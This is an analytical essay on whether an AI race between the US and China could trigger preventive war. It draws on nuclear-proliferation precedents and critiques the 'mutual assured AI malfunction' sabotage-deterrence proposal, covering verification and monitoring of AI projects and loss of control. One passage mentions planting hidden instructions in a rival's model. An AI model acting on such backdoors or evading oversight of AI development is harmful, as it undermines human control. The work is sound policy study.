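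Many Americans who favour racing think a democratic lead would be safer for the world than an authoritarian one. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), says that the survival of the free world is at stake. Later that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

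Someone can want democracies to lead in AI without believing that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy doubts that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear-armed state, but co-wrote *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which says that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure and predicts that this infrastructure will shape the global balance of power.

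The type of government probably matters somewhat. Elections, courts and a free press make it harder for a leader to start an unprovoked war, or at least to keep it secret. America's democratic allies would be far less frightened of an American superintelligence than of a Chinese one. Burdette and Demelash's reasoning implies that these allies would have less reason to attack, because they don't expect the United States to prey on them.

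But China is not an American ally, and its leaders would worry about what the United States could do to them, even if its president was democratically elected. Katzke and Futerman say that Amodei's own words give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Washington may remember the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 as a triumph, but the Chinese Communist Party saw the other great communist power cease to exist.

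Democratic institutions don't solve the commitment problem either. An American president could sincerely promise to treat China well, but the next president might not keep the promise. Democracies have also started preventive wars, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

A democracy that led the race might also not stay democratic. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, probably too much for the usual checks and balances to contain. Racing would make this worse, because the government would have to develop the technology quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

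The argument for a democratic lead is therefore mostly about what would happen after someone wins the race. Even if it is right about that, China would have no less reason to attack beforehand.

### Would either country take the risk?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely, for reasons that overlap with those of Burdette and Demelash. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The first reason is not very reassuring, because the same complacency could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

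*Six Ways* (Burdette et al.) puts more weight on how governments usually behave. It concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards. Delaney, by contrast, sees a significant risk of war in the period before one country develops superintelligence.

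Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the technology. Delaney describes a superintelligence that would probably give its owner a decisive advantage. If governments believed that too, the usual safeguards might fail. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

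Rendall and colleagues answer their own doubts by noting that governments have risked nuclear war before, most famously in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even. That risk is far above any limit in the worked examples. Kennedy accepted this risk to remove missiles that added to an existing Soviet threat without giving Moscow a decisive advantage.

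Still, Kennedy rejected several advisers' calls to bomb the missile sites and chose a naval blockade, which gave both sides time to make a deal. The crisis began with clear photographs of the missiles, whereas a photograph of a data centre would not show whether the AI inside was close to superintelligence. In a similar crisis over AI, a frightened government might well start with an ultimatum or sabotage, and would have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept on much weaker evidence.

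## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

The closest precedent for a race to superintelligence is the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 1945, several governments have seen an enemy come close to acquiring a weapon that they thought would transform the balance of power. Many of them seriously considered attacking first, but few did.

### The American nuclear monopoly

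From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some influential Americans wanted to use this monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons (Malin, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, 2009). According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill reasoned similarly about Stalin's Soviet Union.

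The idea reached senior levels of the US government. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report by an official board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, sent the report to President Truman with the passages on preventive war marked for special attention. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further and argued that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy you. He lost the post in 1950 after recommending a preventive war in an interview.

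Truman later called it foolish to think that war could stop war. Gentile attributes the restraint partly to a widespread belief that America should never strike first and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. There was also a military reason. According to Holloway, a committee told the Joint Chiefs in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviets. The attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, the committee found, but might unite the population against the United States. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe.

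The United States therefore had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, but not a decisive strategic advantage. It did nothing to stop the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the two countries spent the next four decades deterring each other.

### China's bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. An official later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that American officials seriously considered ways to stop China's nuclear program. The CIA studied dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams into China. The Joint Chiefs planned a conventional air raid, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. American officials also asked the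 Soviet Union to help, and it refused.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against attacking. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He also argued that an attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would probably delay China's programme by only four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt it underground. In the terms of Powell's model, Johnson thought the shift in power would be smaller than the losses from fighting to prevent it. Another official, George Rathjens, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

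By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear program by the United States alone, but they were still interested in a joint attack with the Soviets. Burr and Richelson's document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), includes a memo recording this. Johnson was also running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

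The test showed how little Washington had known about China's program. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium. They had also suspected that a plant at Baotou was a plutonium reactor, when it processed uranium. The planners thought bombing the plant would disrupt plutonium production, but it might instead have slowed China down by disrupting uranium processing.

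China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours after its first nuclear test, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Delaying the bomb by four or five years would hardly have prevented China's present rivalry with the United States, though an American who fears China today might still disagree with their conclusion.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China, which already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann says in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Moscow seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant its threats. China took the threats seriously enough to move its leaders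 out of Beijing that October. It also agreed to border talks, so the Soviet Union may have gained something from the threats without carrying them out.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes and which was subject to international inspection. Iran had bombed it the year before but caused only minor damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had waited, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

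Historians still argue about whether the raid helped. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but it was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Malin quotes, said that before the attack "we were only dabbling". Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, so this evidence doesn't prove that the raid backfired, but it does show that destroying a reactor can make a government want nuclear weapons more.

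The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* distinguishes the raid's immediate aim, which Israel achieved, from the broader aim of making Israel safer, which it may not have achieved.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, which North Korea was helping to build and which was not yet operating. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because attacking a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel's raid caused very little. Syria bulldozed the site to hide what had been there, few foreign leaders condemned the raid, and Israel didn't officially admit to it until 2018. Syria never got a bomb, though the civil war that began a few years after the raid may also have kept it from building one.

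### Stuxnet and the attacks on Iran

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it, but neither has officially said so. The attack killed nobody and didn't start a war. Iran replaced the machines and went on expanding its programme, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

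Covert attacks like this are common. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig, 2024) collected preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found that assassination was the most frequent method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. Other countries have mostly responded with words, and how they respond depends heavily on whether the victim complains. An attacked state that wants to avoid a war can therefore help keep the attack quiet, as Syria did.

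On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran openly, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant built inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

Israel called its attack pre-emptive and said that Iran could soon have a bomb. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one. By the usual definition the attack was preventive, because even a finished bomb would have been a future danger rather than an imminent nuclear attack. Defenders of Israel's position reply that a small country can't wait for an enemy to aim a nuclear weapon at it, and that Israel and Iran were already exchanging missile fire in 2024. The first argument, like General Anderson's, treats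 acquiring a weapon as the start of an attack. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, also calls the attack pre-emptive but describes its aim as preserving Israel's nuclear monopoly, which is a preventive aim.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment found that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later suggested up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium.

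The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. This war is harder to classify. The attackers had bombed the nuclear programme so recently that they had less reason to fear an imminent bomb, which makes the war look preventive. But after the fighting in 2025, each side also had reason to expect another attack, so fear of an imminent missile strike and fear of a future Iranian nuclear weapon may both have played a part. The second war also suggests that the attackers did not think the first strikes had solved the problem. Chellaney had warned in 2025 that attacking Iran could make an Iranian bomb inevitable, and it is too early to know whether that was right.

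### How often do states attack, and why?

The most systematic evidence comes from a 2010 statistical study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. They looked for every case since 1941 in which a state used force against nuclear facilities to delay a rival's bomb, including attacks during wars that had started for other reasons. They also looked for every known case in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises the results and applies them to Iran.

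Fuhrmann and Kreps found 16 attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007. Most happened during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of an Iranian power station in the 1980s. They count only two in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann describes roughly ten more pairs of countries in which one side considered an attack. The table includes some of the less familiar pairs.

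| Who considered attacking | Target | What held them back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel attacked Egypt first | Israel kept its nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa's Y Plant | The United States wouldn't help | South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Libya, 1981 | Dimona | Iraq and the Soviet Union weren't interested | No attack by Libya |
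| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Partly fear of international condemnation | Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea's nuclear plants | The likely cost of a war, and then a deal | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

The 2010 study found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had a history of violent conflict with the target state or when the target had an authoritarian government. Past conflict makes a government more afraid that its rival would use the weapon. Many other factors were not statistically significant, including several that affect how much an attack would harm the attacker and how likely it is to succeed. These factors clearly mattered in some individual decisions, as they did over China in 1964, so the study may just have had too few cases to detect their effect.

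In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel did strike Iran in 2025, but by then the two countries had already attacked each other directly. Fuhrmann and Kreps may have been right that earlier fighting makes such a strike more likely, and their forecast may have failed only because it assumed that no such fighting would occur.

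### Do the attacks work?

Malin lists nine cases from 1942 to the Syrian raid and judges that the attackers destroyed their targets in six. Destroying a target is much easier than stopping a nuclear programme, however. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that peacetime raids only modestly delayed the programmes they targeted. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs often missed and attackers often didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities for weeks but left some untouched because it didn't know about them. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after the war.

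The effect of an attack depends largely on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with only a little nuclear technology may give up after an attack, because starting again looks too expensive. A more advanced state may either give up or continue. One that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. The rebuilt programme may also be underground, where foreign governments will find it harder to monitor.

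An attacker therefore does best by striking early. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor easily, partly because the reactor had not started running. But early on, an attacker has the least evidence that the target is building a weapon, and other countries are least likely to accept its reasons for striking.

### What carries over to AI?

Nuclear history supports the claim that governments consider attacking when they expect an enemy to gain a powerful weapon. It also suggests that this fear alone rarely leads them to attack. Most of the attacks carried out in peacetime were against much weaker countries.

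Moyar, reviewing case studies by the political scientist Lyle Goldstein, reports that a very large imbalance in weapons led to instability in four of five main cases and three of seven shorter ones, usually by making war more attractive to the stronger side. *Unfair Fights*, which combines a bargaining model with data on early nuclear programmes, similarly finds that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger. A rising state about to draw level with its rival is not especially likely to be attacked. On this evidence, a preventive attack is less likely between the United States and China than between Israel and Syria, but the danger would be greater if either the United States or China moved far ahead of the other.

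The biggest difference from past cases is that both countries in the AI race have nuclear weapons, while most targets of past attacks had none. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel was already nuclear-armed, but this was during a war and the missiles missed. Fuhrmann names three other cases in which people called for or considered attacking the programme of a nuclear-armed state: the United States against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and Libya against Israel in 1981. None led to an attack. This is some reassurance, but three cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had a 20% chance of ending in an attack, there would still be about a 50% chance of no attack in any of them (0.8³ = 0.51).

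Nuclear programmes are also easier to recognise than a superintelligence project, because they need uranium or plutonium and a few unusual kinds of facility. Even so, American analysts misread the Chinese programme, and inspections at Osirak didn't reassure Israel. A data centre's purpose is even harder to judge from outside, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test. Levy, in *Preventive War*, calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example of a limited shift in power that can trigger an attack, because crossing it makes such a difference. Without an agreed threshold for AI, a government would find it harder to decide when its last chance to act had come.

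After Hiroshima, leaders knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but an official arguing for an attack on an AI programme would have to rely on forecasts. Officials who doubted those forecasts could argue as Robert Johnson did about China. But Kennedy's fears of a nuclear China show that leaders can also overestimate a new weapon, even when they understand its destructive power.

An attack on an AI programme might achieve less than an attack on a reactor like Iraq's Osirak, because developers can store copies of their AI models elsewhere. Scientists' knowledge can survive an air strike in either case, which may be why assassination has been so common in the nuclear cases. But if AI progress became extremely fast, a delay of a few months could matter far more than it did to Israel when it bombed Osirak in 1981.

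Future attacks would probably also work less well than past results suggest. Israel struck Iraq and Syria when each depended on one main facility. Governments tended not to attack harder targets, such as China in 1964, so nobody knows how those attacks would have gone. Some states may never have started a nuclear programme because they feared an attack, so they don't appear in the data. Records of other states considering attacks may still be secret. Historians know a lot about Kennedy's plans because American archives are fairly open, and much less about what Soviet or Chinese leaders considered.

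The finding about authoritarian targets has a similar weakness. Outside the Iran–Iraq War, the United States, Israel and their allies carried out nearly all the attacks, and most of their enemies were dictatorships. The finding may be some evidence of how Washington would see a Chinese AI breakthrough, but it is poor evidence that Beijing would fear an American one less.

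## Could threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace as nuclear deterrence did?

Several governments have sabotaged or bombed an enemy's nuclear programme because they feared what the enemy would do with a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known proposal to keep the peace through the threat of similar attacks on AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls its proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

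### What the proposal says

The argument starts from the danger to everyone else if one country builds superintelligence alone. If that country keeps control of the AI, it may be able to overpower its rivals. If it loses control, the AI may threaten every country, including its allies. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that other states also have the means to stop it, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, and security at most AI companies is lax.

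A worried government would start with espionage. If it didn't like what it found, it could secretly sabotage a rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then destroy data centres with conventional weapons. The last step would be wider attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics over a huge area.

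Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make these threats less dangerous:

- Rivals would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond.
- Countries would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
- Over time they would let rivals verify where their chips are and inspect their data centres.

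The paper offers MAIM both as a description of how states will behave by default and as a policy for keeping that situation stable. Someone could accept the description but reject the policy if, for example, they expect China to sabotage an American superintelligence project and want the United States to defend it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the two claims, and a reader who defended MAIM below their article admitted that the paper could have been clearer.

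Delaney's review breaks the description into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all of China's power (70%). The second is that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60%). The probability that all three are true is therefore about 25%, which is too high to ignore but far too low to call this outcome the default.

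There isn't much sign of MAIM yet. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts don't expect a moment when China is at a profound disadvantage. This doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, because the activity they most want to deter is fully automated AI research, which no country has achieved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may be the default, but says its stability would depend on whether each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

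### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does each side threaten? | To destroy the attacker's cities | To delay or wreck the rival's AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
| When would it carry out the threat? | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival succeeds, when nobody may have attacked anyone |
| Can it see the trigger? | Usually, because satellites and radar detect missiles | Only partly, because AI improves gradually and indoors |
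| Can it count the rival's forces? | Roughly | It can count large data centres, but not better algorithms |
| Would the attacked side recover? | Not for decades, if ever | Possibly within months |
| What if one side doubts the threat? | It is still likely to hold back, because a mistake would be fatal | It may carry on, so the other side has to attack or give way |

MAIM differs most from MAD in when a government has to act. Under MAD, neither side has to do anything unless the other attacks, while under MAIM a government may have to strike a nuclear-armed rival that has only trained an AI model. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

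Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because those efforts led to open air strikes in 2025 and a war in 2026, against a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Doubt about whether a threat will be carried out also weakens a threat of sabotage more than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that sees only a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation will still be very reluctant to attack, because it could lose its cities, but a 5% chance of sabotage probably won't stop it from building its AI.

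Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, such as a clear trigger, certainty about who attacked, and a retaliatory force that survives. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right that an anonymous attack can do damage, but it works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as one. If a training run fails and nobody admits responsibility, the victim may blame a software fault, and it won't know whose demands to meet.

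### Would anyone see the trigger?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't watch each other's AI closely enough for MAIM to be stable. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American ones, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

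Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might overlook a new design that puts China far ahead. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and progress may be too fast for them to keep up. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent with enough access to monitor a project can probably also steal from it.

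Research on verifying AI treaties gives some idea of what outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do much better. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though this doesn't always show where the chips are.

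A project to build superintelligence would probably need far more than 10 megawatts of electricity, so rivals should be able to find the building, but knowing what is happening inside is much harder. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Suppose China is watching 50 large American data centres, one of which is running fully automated AI research. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising that one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so each alarm has only about a 16% chance of being right. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, they would have to cut their error rate on the other 49 from 10% to below 2%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises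 whenever dangerous projects are rare and look much like ordinary ones.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line that would provoke sabotage if a project crossed it. The line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. They distinguish this from today's research, where AI helps people.

But companies are likely to move from one to the other gradually. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could still only guess how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge this from outside, while the company tried to keep its secrets.

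*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a salami-slicing problem. A country can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Waiting until research is fully automated would also leave very little time to respond. An earlier line would give more warning, but companies can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training. A model that is good at ordinary programming will probably be useful for AI research too, so it would be hard to ban models that can do AI research without also banning models that are good at programming.

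AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One saw the same dilemma, saying that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and say that a rival would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

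Ambiguous threats can deter. But everybody would know if a cyberattack had shut down the American power grid, and no country would come close to doing that by accident, whereas AI companies approach the proposed red line in their normal business. A vague threat might make them more careful, or they might get used to nothing happening when they approach the line.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. The objection applies most strongly to a country that already hides its AI well. At present, ordinary espionage could provide enough information to start negotiations. China would probably find spying easier than the United States would, because American companies are more open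 and Chinese companies work closely with their government.

### Could a state hide or protect its AI?

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state expecting sabotage could defend itself by putting data centres underground, spreading training across many sites, or moving the work elsewhere after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres produce too much heat to bury easily, and that defending against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind in the race.

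This seems right for now, but it may not stay true. Koopmanschap and Barten find that if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, detecting hidden data centres will be the first part of a control system to fail. Smaller sites use less electricity and employ fewer people, and there are far more ordinary buildings that look like them.

Better security could also leave MAIM possible but make it more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over a race, but warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. A rival could then threaten them only with missiles. The milder steps on the ladder give both sides time to negotiate, and without them the rival would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

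States would therefore have to deliberately leave their most valuable AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Delaney's review says that supporters of MAIM might want to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what the projects are doing. A government would find that very hard to accept. A weakness that reassures China could also let in criminals or terrorists, and China might steal the model instead of disabling it. Theft would at least narrow the gap between the two countries, which is why the reader who defended MAIM considered it a kind of sabotage.

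### Would sabotage work well enough to deter?

MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. The state making the threat must also appear able and willing to carry it out. The threatened state must care about what it stands to lose and gain, and the punishment must outweigh the gain it hopes for.

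Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to a saved copy. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI companies could stop a similar attack by switching off the power. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI, but the sabotage has never stopped AI development. The games are weak evidence, since their players and designers decide what sabotage achieves.

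Merely delaying American AI might still be enough. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so setting the United States back by six months would remove most of its lead, though China would have to keep repeating the sabotage. Delaney's review adds that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or just claim that it had, so that the US military wouldn't dare to use it.

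Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make it suffer even if the plan succeeds. A threat to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that such a threat gives a state little reason to stop, because it would end up in much the same position, without the programme, whether it obeyed or was attacked.

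Suppose, for illustration, that a country values superintelligence at 20 and loses 1 by trying to build it. If it risks no further loss, it will try unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of stopping it, since a 5% chance of 20 is worth 1. If trying also brings a punishment that would lose it another 10, such as attacks on its ports, it will give up when sabotage has more than a 45% chance of success. A government that can't rely on sabotage therefore has a strong incentive to threaten something worse than sabotage, and Abecassis expects this to make MAIM much more dangerous.

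Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real, but slowing a race and gathering information about it is much less than MAD achieved.

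### Would the threats themselves cause a war?

The RAND critics worry most about escalation. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If a country did believe the threat, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough. The threat might also encourage a country to develop AI faster, because reaching superintelligence before the attack came would let it prevent the attack.

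The number of targets matters less if only a few data centres are large enough for the most advanced training. But a smaller attack could still provoke a violent response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. American nuclear weapons might therefore deter China from trying to stop the United States from building superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026) is more optimistic about leaders' resolve, and suggests that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce restraint on others.

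Secrecy adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues note that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had compromised its systems. It would then be overconfident, and its rival could not correct the mistake without revealing the intrusion.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, countries will fear each other with or without the doctrine, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. They say that discussing red lines beforehand should make panic less likely. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is a form of self-defence.

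The first part of this reply is fair. If governments come to believe in a decisive advantage, they will consider sabotage even if no paper has proposed it. But a declared policy would also require them to plant malware in advance, prepare strikes and convince each other that their threats were serious, all of which looks like preparation for an attack. The claim of self-defence has a similar weakness, since each country could make it about the other. The parts of MAIM that would clearly reduce the danger are communication and verification. These don't depend on threats of sabotage, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would agree to them without such pressure. Mazarr would instead make AI infrastructure harder to attack, as would Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026).

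### Why a shared catastrophe might not slow the race

Under MAD, the more terrible a war would be, the less anyone wants to start it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that fear of catastrophe doesn't deter countries in the same way in a race to AGI. Tan models two countries, each deciding whether to deploy an AGI that might escape human control.

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, which is the easier case to follow. In the standoff, a country can pay a cost I to launch a disarming strike. With probability p the strike succeeds and wins a prize V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. If the country waits, nothing happens and it gets 0. Striking is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I, so it is better than waiting only if the prize is larger than

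V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

In the AGI race, p is the chance that the AGI is safe. The country that deploys it again gets pV − (1 − p)D − I. But Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. The country that waited then wins nothing and still suffers the expected damage, (1 − p)D, because an AI out of control would harm everyone. The damage is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison, and deploying is better whenever the prize is larger than

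V = I/p

The table shows how large the prize has to be when I = 1 and D = 100.

| Chance of success | Prize needed for a nuclear strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

If the damage doubles to 200, the figures for a nuclear strike rise to 23, 202 and 1,810, while those for AGI stay the same.

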